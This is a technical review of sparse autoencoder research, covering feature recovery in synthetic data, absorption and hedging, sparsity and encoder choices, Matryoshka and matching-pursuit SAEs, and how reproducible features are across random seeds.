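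Width had the largest effect on the share of matched features. With half the pairs nested and $\lambda$ at 0.001, doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the share from 0.001 to 0.036, or from about 0.3 features per run to about nine. Splits appeared only in the wider SAEs. Nesting, which the experiment was designed to study, made little difference.

Longer training did not help. Plascencia doubled the number of updates in the best setting with 256 latents, and the median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. He then replaced the protocol's updates, each based on the whole dataset, with the usual small random batches. The SAEs reached a similar plateau 64 times faster, so he could run all 165 settings, or 3,300 runs. Again there were no full recoveries or mergers, and the best setting matched 4.6 per cent of the features. (A third of these runs had only 128 latents, so they could not have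 recovered all 256 features.)

### How much the failure proves

Full recovery is a very strict criterion. If each feature independently had a 98 per cent chance of a match, a run would recover all 256 only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The share of features matched is more informative, and it stays low even with a looser cosine cut-off of 0.90, where the best setting with 256 latents found 9 per cent of the features and the best with 512 found 13 per cent.

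The absence of mergers is weaker evidence because the test for them is stricter. A latent whose cosine with its feature is 0.95 can be 0.32 away and still count as recovering it, but a merged latent must be within 0.05 of a combination of two features. Many diffuse latents could be blends too rough to pass this test.

The number of active features may also have made recovery difficult. A standard rule from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, gives the number of dimensions that is roughly enough to identify $K$ active features among $m$ known random directions:

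$$n \approx 2K\ln(m/K).$$

For eight active features among 256, this rule gives 55 dimensions, close to the 64 available. For ten it gives 65, and more than a quarter of inputs have ten or more active features when none are nested. However, the rule is cautious. If the solver is also restricted to non-negative strengths, the sharp threshold for eight features is only about 31 dimensions. When every pair is nested, only about four features are active on average, but the best matched share in the small-batch runs was still 4.5 per cent. Half the features are rare in that case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density, but the theoretical limit on density is unlikely to fully explain the low matched share.

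The encoder is a more likely obstacle. Compressed sensing assumes a solver that can compare many combinations of features, whereas an SAE encoder takes one weighted sum per latent. When about eight features are active in 64 dimensions, the sum along one feature's direction includes interference with a standard deviation of about 0.54, while the feature's own strength is 1 to 2. By rough calculation, a latent with exactly the right direction and the best threshold would have an F1 score of only about 0.67. Nelson and colleagues note that computing sparse codes in a single pass is hard even when the dictionary is known. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the number of features, the limited data or the path of training caused the diffuse phase.

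The experiment also covers only ordinary L1 SAEs. In the ten settings that followed the protocol, their codes were at least ten times as dense as the true codes, so the experiment does not show what an SAE with the correct L0 would have learned. All the runs used the same 256 directions, and Plascencia lists other sets of directions and other types of SAE as next steps.

### Frequency and competition for latents

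Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) got much better results with TopK SAEs in *Position*. They built data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active on each input, and trained the SAE with 16 latents and the correct $k$. The average cosine similarity between matched latents and features was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an L1 SAE.

The next experiments varied the number of latents relative to features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the average match with the true directions was 0.95, but the match between two runs was only 0.77. Several latents fitted the same feature about equally well, so the best-matching set differed from run to run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the match with the true directions was 0.75 and the match between runs was 0.60.

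To study frequency, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten clusters of 80. Each input drew on one cluster, chosen with a probability that followed Zipf's law, and contained eight features from it. After training a TopK SAE with 80 latents, they matched latents to features and counted how many went to each cluster. The number of latents $D_i$ for a cluster with probability $p_i$ was approximately

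$$D_i = N\,\frac{p_i^{\,b}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,b}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of latents. The exponent $b$ was between 1.26 and 1.46, depending on how steeply the probabilities fell. For the Zipf case it was 1.34, so a cluster ten times as common as another received about 22 times as many latents. By this formula, the most common cluster gets 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest gets one or two. The latents of common clusters also matched the true directions better.

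This is more unequal than Michaud and colleagues' allocation model allows, since in that model a feature ten times as common as another gets at most ten times as many latents. But the model does not cover clusters whose features occur eight at a time. Perhaps the first few latents given to such a cluster achieve little, which would favour clusters that already have many latents.

Song and colleagues measure competition within a cluster by its *local redundancy factor*, the number of latents it receives divided by the number of features it contains. In this experiment the factor is about 0.45 for the most common cluster and 0.02 for the rarest. A factor well below 1 means that the SAE cannot represent all the cluster's features separately. Two equally common features can therefore differ in their chance of recovery if one competes with many more features for its cluster's latents. A factor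 above 1 allows full recovery but brings back the ambiguity between runs. No cluster's factor could exceed 1 here, because the SAE had only as many latents as a single cluster had features.

A larger version had 50,000 clusters of eight features and SAEs with 80 to 10,000 latents. Song and colleagues trained several SAEs of each size and compared the similarity of matched latents with how often they fired. The relationship was weak with 80 or 160 latents, clearer with 1,000 and strong with 10,000. They conclude that a wider SAE gives more clusters enough latents to be learned reproducibly. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that surplus latents reduce agreement between runs, since the most common clusters should have the largest surplus.

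These numbers probably do not carry over to language models, because the clustered data had only 20 dimensions. A random direction in 20 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 random features, so the match of about 0.74 that these SAEs achieved when all clusters were equally common is only slightly better than chance. The compressed-sensing rule would require 37 dimensions even if the active cluster were known. The larger version had 100,000 training examples for 50,000 clusters, and clusters beyond about the 10,000th most common appeared less than once on average. Rare features could have been irreproducible at any SAE width because they hardly appeared in the training data. The experiments support the order in which clusters gain latents more strongly than the exact exponent.

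### A larger and less crowded benchmark

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is closer to the scale of a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Their base frequencies range from 0.05 to 40 per cent of inputs. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings cannot be active together. Weak random correlations also link the features more generally. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than there are true features.

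Interference is less severe than in Plascencia's data. Its standard deviation along any one direction is about 1, compared with typical feature strengths of 4 to 5. A single weighted sum is therefore almost enough to detect a feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features, and the classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.974.

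None of the five types of SAE did as well as the classifiers. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, peaked at about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the cause is the SAEs' design and training, since every feature is a direction and the classifiers' results show that the information is accessible. But the classifiers were trained with labels and did not have to share a limited dictionary with 12,288 other features. A narrow SAE can reduce its squared-error loss by mixing several features in one latent.

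When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, more overlap between features generally made recovery worse. Only the Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed its inputs better as overlap increased, but its latents matched the true features less well. This SAE chooses its active latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. A stronger encoder can therefore use accidental overlaps to lower the reconstruction error, so it would not necessarily have solved the problem in Plascencia's experiment.

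The benchmark is well suited to testing whether frequency predicts recovery, but the published results are averages over latents. In his study of benchmark reliability, Chanin assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. The cut-off is unlikely to be sharp, because frequency falls slowly with rank in this benchmark, more slowly than firing rates do in the trained SAEs discussed earlier. The 3,000th and 5,000th features differ in frequency by less than a factor of two, so differences in strength or position in the feature hierarchy could easily lead the SAE to learn the rarer one instead.

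The benchmark's features may overlap by a realistic amount even though there are few of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the overlap between random directions depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. A billion features in about 2,000 dimensions, roughly as many dimensions as Gemma-2-2B has, would have nearest neighbours about as close as those in the benchmark. In Plascencia's data, the typical nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.37, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. Real features may not point in random directions, however.

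### Chess and Othello

Board games offer a compromise between artificial vectors and ordinary text. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, from which the researchers could work out the exact position at every point. They therefore knew whether a statement such as "there is a knight on f3" was true, but did not know beforehand how the model represented it.

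They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on 512-dimensional activations and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the best F1 score any latent achieved for each combination of piece and square, then averaged these scores. For board reconstruction, they labelled each latent with every property that was true at least 95 per cent of the times it fired, then used the labels of all the active latents to predict the position. The table gives the best results.

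| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Supervised linear classifiers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs kept most of the information about the board but rarely had a single latent that reliably matched a given property. Several narrow latents could each activate for the knight on f3 in different circumstances and together cover most cases. This may be partly because the properties are not very sparse. In an Othello position with 32 discs, 32 of the 128 listed properties are true at once, and a sparse code can use fewer active latents by representing common arrangements of discs instead of individual discs. Some latents matched more abstract properties, such as a rook threatening a queen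 anywhere on the board.

SAEs with 8,192 latents scored better on these measures than SAEs with 4,096, although the two widths looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and preserved model performance.

Researchers still use this test. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for instance, scores SAEs with 8,192 latents on an Othello model and counts a latent's label only if it holds on at least ten positions. Researchers could also use the game records to count exactly how often each property occurs, including rare ones such as a white king in the far corner. The overall coverage scores in Karvonen and colleagues' study average over common and rare properties, so they don't show how frequency affects coverage.

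### Which settings favour recovery

Recovery was best in small problems with few active features, enough latents and a TopK encoder with a suitable $k$. Song and colleagues' experiment with 16 features was of this kind, as was Bal's, in which a TopK SAE matched 22 features. The choice of encoder can make a large difference even when the width and L0 are correct, as it did in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, where TopK did best. TopK has no such lead on SynthSAEBench, where a variant that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch performed about as well as JumpReLU. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths very variable, the L1 SAE matched the feature directions best. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the true number of active features.

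High frequency alone does not ensure recovery. In Plascencia's data without nesting, every feature occurs on one input in 32. For an SAE with 512 latents, the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet would put the threshold at about one in 512, so every feature is 16 times as common as the rule requires. The best SAE of that size still matched fewer than 5 per cent of the features. Anthropic's test, which relied on explanations, is easier to pass than a cosine of 0.95, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap because the typical best cosine is so low.

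The only direct evidence here that SAEs recover common features better than rare ones comes from Song and colleagues' clusters, which are in a very crowded space. Frequency is therefore more useful for ranking features within one SAE than for predicting how many it will recover. That number also depends on how strongly active features interfere with one another and whether the encoder can separate them.

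## How co-occurrence, the sparsity setting and the encoder change what is learned

An SAE can learn a poor latent for a concept even when the concept is frequent enough to get one. The latent may fail to activate on some of the concept's occurrences, or its direction may include part of another concept. Which of these happens depends on how features occur together, how many latents the SAE may use at once, and which regions of activation space its encoder can pick out. The designer chooses the sparsity setting and the encoder, and can partly measure co-occurrence.

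### Absorption in numbers

Suppose the feature "animal" is active on 10 per cent of inputs and "dog" on 2 per cent, always together with "animal". Both features have strength 1 when active, and their directions are perpendicular. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct every input exactly in two ways.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent fires on | 10% of inputs | 8% (animals other than dogs) |
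| Dog latent fires on | 2% | 2% |
| Direction of the dog latent | dog | animal + dog |
| Expected L0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Expected L1 cost | 0.12 | 0.108 |

With absorption, the dog latent points halfway between the two features. If its direction has length 1, it needs a strength of 1.41 to reconstruct both, so the L1 penalty is 0.08 + 0.02 × 1.41 = 0.108. The reconstruction is just as good, but the animal latent is now inactive on every dog. Its precision is still 1, while its recall drops to 0.8 and its F1 score to 0.89.

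Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a general version. They let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 set the degree of absorption. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$, and the child's latent supplies the missing $\delta$ of the parent. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, and the L1 cost is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent alone}},$$

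which is lowest at full absorption. In the proof, the child's direction can become longer than 1, so the cost in the example would fall to 0.10. With the length fixed at 1, the saving is smaller, but full absorption is still the cheapest option.

Since the error is zero either way, even a tiny penalty favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features, using a $\lambda$ of 0.00003. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then allowed one feature (the child), active on 5 per cent of inputs, to occur only alongside another (the parent), active on 25 per cent. The child's latent came to include the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present.

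Training also favors absorption in TopK SAEs because merging frees a place among the top $k$. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with 12 features and the batch variant of TopK. Absorption still appeared when they set $k$ to 2, close to the true average of 2.1 active features.

Absorption still occurs, but more weakly, when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the child occurred without its parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1 when the parent was alone. Variable strengths also weaken absorption, because one merged direction cannot reproduce every ratio of parent to child. In an SAE trained on a parent of varying strength, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength was 0.75. Some parent latents are therefore likely to fire weakly rather than not at all. These toy models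 all have plenty of dimensions for their features. In Plascencia's far more crowded data, no clean mergers appeared.

### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in language models, because every word that starts with S is a child of "starts with S" and the correct labels are easy to obtain. They tested Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations and picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the classifier's. In every SAE, these latents had a lower average F1 score than the classifiers.

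An SAE on layer 3 shows one reason. Its latent for "starts with S" has an F1 score of 0.81 but does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

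They counted a case as absorption if the classifier recognised the letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and one other latent pointing partly in the letter's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0. The measured rate is probably too low, because the test leaves out cases where the parent latents fire weakly or several latents share the absorption.

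The toy model explains the effect of width. A word's latent can absorb the feature for its first letter only if the word has its own latent, and a wider SAE has latents for more words. It is harder to explain which letters are affected. Absorption rates varied widely between letters, and the affected letters differed between SAEs, even though English spelling was the same for all of them.

A letter's feature can also split across latents without any loss. One SAE had separate latents for capital L and lower-case l, which together identified the letter much better than either did alone. To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues added latents to a classifier one at a time and looked for a jump of more than 0.03 in the F1 score. Splits were more common at low L0.

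### Hedging when there are too few latents

Now suppose the SAE has only one latent for both "animal" and "dog". A latent that pointed exactly along "animal" would leave the whole dog component unexplained. Tilting it slightly towards "dog" adds a small error on other animals but removes a larger one on dogs. If a share $q$ of the parent's occurrences include the child, and both features have strength 1, the best angle $\theta$ between the latent and the parent satisfies

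$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{1-q}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.2 and the angle is 13 degrees, which gives cosines of 0.97 with "animal" and 0.23 with "dog". If half of all animals were dogs, the angle would be 32 degrees and the cosine with "animal" would be 0.85, below a recovery cut-off of 0.90.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this mixing hedging. They trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features, also with $q$ at 0.2, and the child's component in the latent was about a quarter of the parent's. The formula gives 0.24, so the counts alone are enough to predict the size of the effect here. A higher L1 penalty doesn't reduce the mixing, because the child appears only where the latent already fires.

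Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. In the next experiment, the second feature occurred on 20 per cent of the inputs with the first feature and on 10 per cent of those without it. The SAE's single latent mixed the two features when the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ was 0.001 but learned the first feature cleanly when $\lambda$ was 0.1. When the two percentages were swapped, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a higher penalty made no difference. When the features were independent, the latent was clean, but the constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction included a fifth of the second feature. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly whether the correlation was positive or negative.

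Narrowing an SAE to avoid absorption can therefore cause hedging instead. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained on another 250 million. They also continued training each original SAE on the same tokens. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, the old latents' directions should move along those of the new latents. Their measure of hedging is the size of this movement minus the movement along 64 random directions.

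On Gemma-2-2B, it was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider SAEs, and it was still above zero at 65,536. L0 had a smaller effect. When a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents, it fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new direction fired on "rel", an attribute used for these and other links. The "rel" latent looks like a parent that had contained part of its child. The overall figures are less certain because random directions are a lenient baseline. Activations do not fill their space evenly, and any reorganisation among related latents could exceed that baseline.

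### When the sparsity setting is wrong

Setting $k$ too low can make an SAE learn the wrong directions. Suppose A and B are perpendicular features of strength 1. Each occurs alone on 10 per cent of inputs, and both occur together on 5 per cent. An SAE with two latents and $k = 2$ can reconstruct every input exactly by using the true directions. With $k = 1$, only one latent can be active at a time, so the true directions leave out one feature whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.05. The SAE can reduce this to 0.029 by turning A's latent 22.5 degrees towards B and also using it for the joint inputs. The two latents then have a cosine of 0.38, although the features are perpendicular.

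Suppose A and B never occur together, but $k$ is 2. Then the wider pair of directions from the earlier uniqueness example, (0.89, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), fits as well as the true pair. The directions in the wider pair have a cosine of −0.80, and only $k = 1$ would rule them out.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that latents mix features when L0 is too low or too high. It proposes using the angles between latents to guide the choice of L0, since the correct latents should be closer to perpendicular. As both examples show, this can reveal a wrong setting without knowledge of the true features. But it requires a trained SAE, so it can guide the choice only after the first run. It could also mislead if the true features have similar directions, as neighbouring points on a manifold do, or if the SAE is too narrow.

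Peng and colleagues tested the effect of $k$ in SAEs trained on embeddings, the vectors that a model uses to represent whole texts. They raised $k$ from 32 in their smallest SAEs to 128 in their largest. The latent for words starting with "a" got worse at intermediate widths and recovered in the widest SAEs. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same $k$ as the largest, the dip disappeared. A restrictive $k$ had apparently caused the dip by favouring mergers.

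They also compared the directions of 22 latents for word beginnings. The median cosine between pairs was 0.144 in an SAE with about 33,000 latents and $k = 64$, and 0.008 in one with 131,000 latents and $k = 128$. This fits the proposed guide, although width and $k$ changed together. Based on such results, Peng and colleagues suggest that the tight clusters of related latents in Anthropic's large SAEs are a sign that the sparsity penalty was too strong. In their simulations, $k$ had to be suitable for recovery but did not have to be exact.

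Song and colleagues use a classical uniqueness theorem to explain why their TopK SAE matched 16 known features almost perfectly. The theorem guarantees a unique dictionary for a specially chosen set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ inputs, which is about 940,000 for 16 features and $k = 3$. Their SAE nearly recovered the features from 50,000 ordinary inputs. The theorem also assumes that $k$ equals the number of active features, so it does not cover an SAE with a different $k$.

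Even the correct average L0 may not suit every feature. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. The average F1 score peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but rare letters such as z did best at the lowest L0 available. The best L0 also depended on the purpose. When the researchers used letter latents to make the model answer with a different letter, an L0 of 75 to 150 worked best, in layers where detection peaked at a lower L0.

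### Which concepts an encoder can isolate

JumpReLU latents, like ReLU latents, fire on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the inputs that activate it lie in a wedge of directions around its own. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that choosing an encoder also means making an assumption about the data. Choosing ReLU or JumpReLU means assuming that a plane can separate each concept from the rest, while choosing TopK means assuming that concepts differ in angle.

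In a simple two-dimensional example, three equally common concepts have inputs clustered tightly around A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.5, 0.5). For any ReLU latent, the weighted sum at C is the average of the sums at A and B. A latent that fires on C must therefore also fire on A or B, so its F1 score for C cannot exceed 0.67. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and a latent in each concept's direction avoids this limit, because at C, C's latent has a sum of 0.71 and the other two have 0.5. With $k = 2$, C's latent would also fire on A and B.

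TopK has the opposite weakness, because without encoder biases it selects the same latents for two concepts that differ only in magnitude. If the concepts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 0), each latent's weighted sum is three times as large for the second, so the ranking of the latents doesn't change. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 2 can fire on only the second.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the idea on artificial clusters in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had low F1 scores on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, and TopK also performed poorly on it. A second test used 128-dimensional clusters, and some clusters varied in many more directions than others. TopK reconstructed a cluster badly when it varied in more than $k$ directions, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted the number of active latents to some extent. Each input in these tests belongs to one cluster,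 whereas a language model's activation may contain dozens of features, so the tests are closer to classification than to separating features in superposition.

The same weaknesses appeared in a small language model trained on formal languages and in the vision model DINOv2 on photographs from ten classes. In both cases, Hindupur and colleagues' SpaDE encoder produced latents that were more specific to single concepts. SpaDE compares an input with stored points by distance and lets the number of active latents vary. According to the full paper, *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), SpaDE has an assumption of its own, that concepts are separated by distance.

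### Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct its input several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. Its loss adds up the losses of all the levels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\big(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m\rVert^2 + \lambda S_m\big).$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents, $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, and $\beta_m$ is the level's weight. If the first level contains the animal latent but not the dog latent, that level's reconstruction gets worse when the animal latent doesn't fire on dogs, which discourages absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) showed this on artificial parent and child features, where a standard SAE with the correct number of latents absorbed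 the parents and a Matryoshka SAE did not. Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark showed that the benefit carries over to language models.

But the first levels are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so *Feature Hedging* tests whether the two errors can cancel out. Its toy model had one parent and three children, each present on 15 per cent of the parent's occurrences. The parent's latent showed absorption when trained with only the full SAE's loss, and hedging when trained with only the inner level's loss. Giving the inner level's loss a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect result.

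The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five levels on Gemma-2-2B. SAEs that gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs at detecting concepts with a few latents, at removing chosen concepts, and on splitting. They still did well on absorption. However, higher weights on the inner levels worked better in a related test on removing misleading correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. They also show that one set of weights cannot always balance every parent and child. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not ensure that the same useful latents return at another sparsity setting.

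The matching-pursuit SAE instead changes the encoder, which chooses active latents one at a time. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues designed it for hierarchies in which parents and children are perpendicular but siblings may overlap. After each step, what is left of the input is perpendicular to the latent just chosen, which helps the encoder find a child once it has removed the parent. On an artificial tree of features, the matching-pursuit SAE preserved the relations both within and between levels, while standard and Matryoshka SAEs did not.

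The reconstruction improves with every step, so a user can change the number of active latents after training. Training may still reward absorption, though, because a merged "animal and dog" latent saves a step. The method's poorer matches under heavy overlap on SynthSAEBench suggest that it suits a particular kind of hierarchy and does not fix interference in general.

### Forecasts from counts and settings

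A designer with labelled text can count how often concepts occur together and use the frequency threshold to guess which concepts will get a latent. The toy experiments suggest the following forecasts for a standard SAE when the more common concept in a pair has a latent.

| How the rarer concept occurs | If it also gets a latent | If it gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the common one | Absorption, so the common concept's latent misses it | Hedging, by an angle that depends on $q$ |
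| More often with the common one than without it | Separate latents, or partial absorption if they are nearly inseparable | Positive mixing, unless the L1 penalty is high enough |
| Less often with the common one than without it | Separate latents | Negative mixing |

The forecast for absorption can include a worst case. Suppose a letter begins 1,000 words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. If the ten most common words have their own latents, and these fully absorb the letter, the letter's latent will have a recall of 0.61 in running text. If a wider SAE has such latents for the hundred most common words, recall falls to 0.31. A test that counts each word in the vocabulary once, like the first-letter test, would show little of either loss.

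Real SAEs are likely to do better than the worst case because absorption is often partial. The variation between letters shows that counts cannot be used to predict which parent features absorption will affect most. The hedging angle is exact only for a single latent and two perpendicular features of equal strength. In a language model, one latent may hedge across hundreds of features, many of them unlabeled.

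The penalty also affects which level of a hierarchy survives. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a critical value for a parent whose children each add a perpendicular component of size $\alpha$, with a penalty $\lambda$ on every active latent. When $k$ children are active, a standard SAE can use $k$ child latents that each include the parent, at a cost of $\lambda k$. It can also use one parent latent, at a cost of $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The second option is cheaper when

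$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For a Matryoshka SAE that already has the parent latent, the threshold is $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, this threshold is 0.25 and the other is 0.375, so the Matryoshka SAE loses its specific latents at a weaker penalty. The Matryoshka result also assumes that the first latent aligns with the parent. Both formulas require $\alpha$, which can't be determined from word counts.

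The best $k$ is the hardest of these settings to predict because it depends on how many features are active on a typical input. Labels can give a lower bound. If the average token has 20 labelled concepts with separate directions, a $k$ of 10 is very probably too low, but we cannot tell from the labels whether the right value is 30 or 300.

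## What repeats across random seeds, sizes and training data

Every SAE starts from random weights. Researchers test how much the result depends on them by training the same SAE several times and changing only the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate those weights. If a feature appears in some runs and not in others, then even someone who knew the data and settings perfectly could predict only the probability of finding it.

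### Runs that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. To compare two SAEs, they paired the latents one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

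Two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features by this test. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Most pairs of features either matched closely or had little in common, so the exact cut-off makes little difference to the result.

The shared fraction fell as the SAEs got wider or $k$ got larger, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose also cite two earlier studies in which SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90 per cent of their latents. Those SAEs were narrower and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. In one of the studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also determined which text samples the SAE saw.

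The figure of 42 per cent is somewhat uncertain. An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives 53 per cent for what appears to be the same setup and test. The later paper does not explain the difference.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but the two experiments differ in the model, the width, the part of the layer and the use of encoder weights. One-to-one pairing is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they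 used it.

### A limit on forecasts

The shared fraction limits how accurate a complete forecast can be. Suppose each run learns $n$ distinct features, and let $p_i$ be the probability that a run learns feature $i$. These probabilities add up to $n$. Two independent runs both learn feature $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so the expected shared fraction is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

Now suppose the designer writes down a list $L$ of $n$ features before training. The expected share of the list that the SAE will learn is

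$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L} p_i \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L} p_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{s}.$$

The first inequality holds because an average is never larger than the square root of the average of the squares. The second holds because the features outside the list can only add to the sum. With $s = 0.3$, the expected hit rate cannot exceed 0.55. This bound follows from the definitions above and does not appear in any of the studies.

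The best list's expected hit rate also has a lower limit of $s$, because the features from an earlier run form a list of the right length with an expected hit rate of $s$.

| SAE | Shared fraction | Hit rate of the best full-length list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TopK, 131,072 latents | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK, 32,768 latents | 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Apparently the same setup, in EleutherAI's post | 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
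| GPT-2 small, TopK, 16,384 latents | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.87 |

The bound applies only to lists at least as long as the dictionary. If 30 per cent of an SAE's features appear in every run and the rest never appear twice, a full-length list would have a hit rate of about 0.30, but a shorter list of just the reliable features would be entirely correct. If instead every feature on the best list has a 0.55 probability of appearing in a given run, a shorter list does no better. In both cases two runs share about 30 per cent of their features, so comparing two runs does not distinguish them.

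The derivation also assumes that the runs are independent, that each latent stands for one feature, and that two latents either match or do not. With a cosine cut-off, however, one direction can match two latents that do not match each other. If two latents have a cosine of 0.6, for example, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.89 with both. A list of such directions could therefore beat the bound. So could a list of broad concepts, because a forecast that San Francisco will get a latent is correct in both runs even if the two latents point in different directions.

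### Which latents reappear

Comparing more than two runs shows how reliability varies between latents. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of a match in each of the other runs, only about 1 per cent would have gone unmatched. Many latents must therefore be close to unrepeatable, so the rest must match more than 42 per cent of the time on average.

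Gerasimov and colleagues found the same division on GPT-2. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. (Another table in the paper gives 45 and 8 per cent for the same layer and width, so differences of a few points mean little.) A list of the roughly 8,500 reliable latents would have an expected hit rate of at least 95 per cent. But making that list requires training many SAEs, so a forecast before any training needs some other sign that a feature will be reliable.

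Frequency is one such sign, but a loose one. The reliable latents fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and the unreliable ones on 0.18 per cent. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the latents that fired most often had matches in every run and the rarest had none, but many unmatched latents fired more often than matched ones. EleutherAI's post suggests that different runs may absorb different words into their latents, which would make even common latents differ. The paper gives a reason to doubt this explanation, since raising $k$ should reduce absorption but also reduced the overlap between runs.

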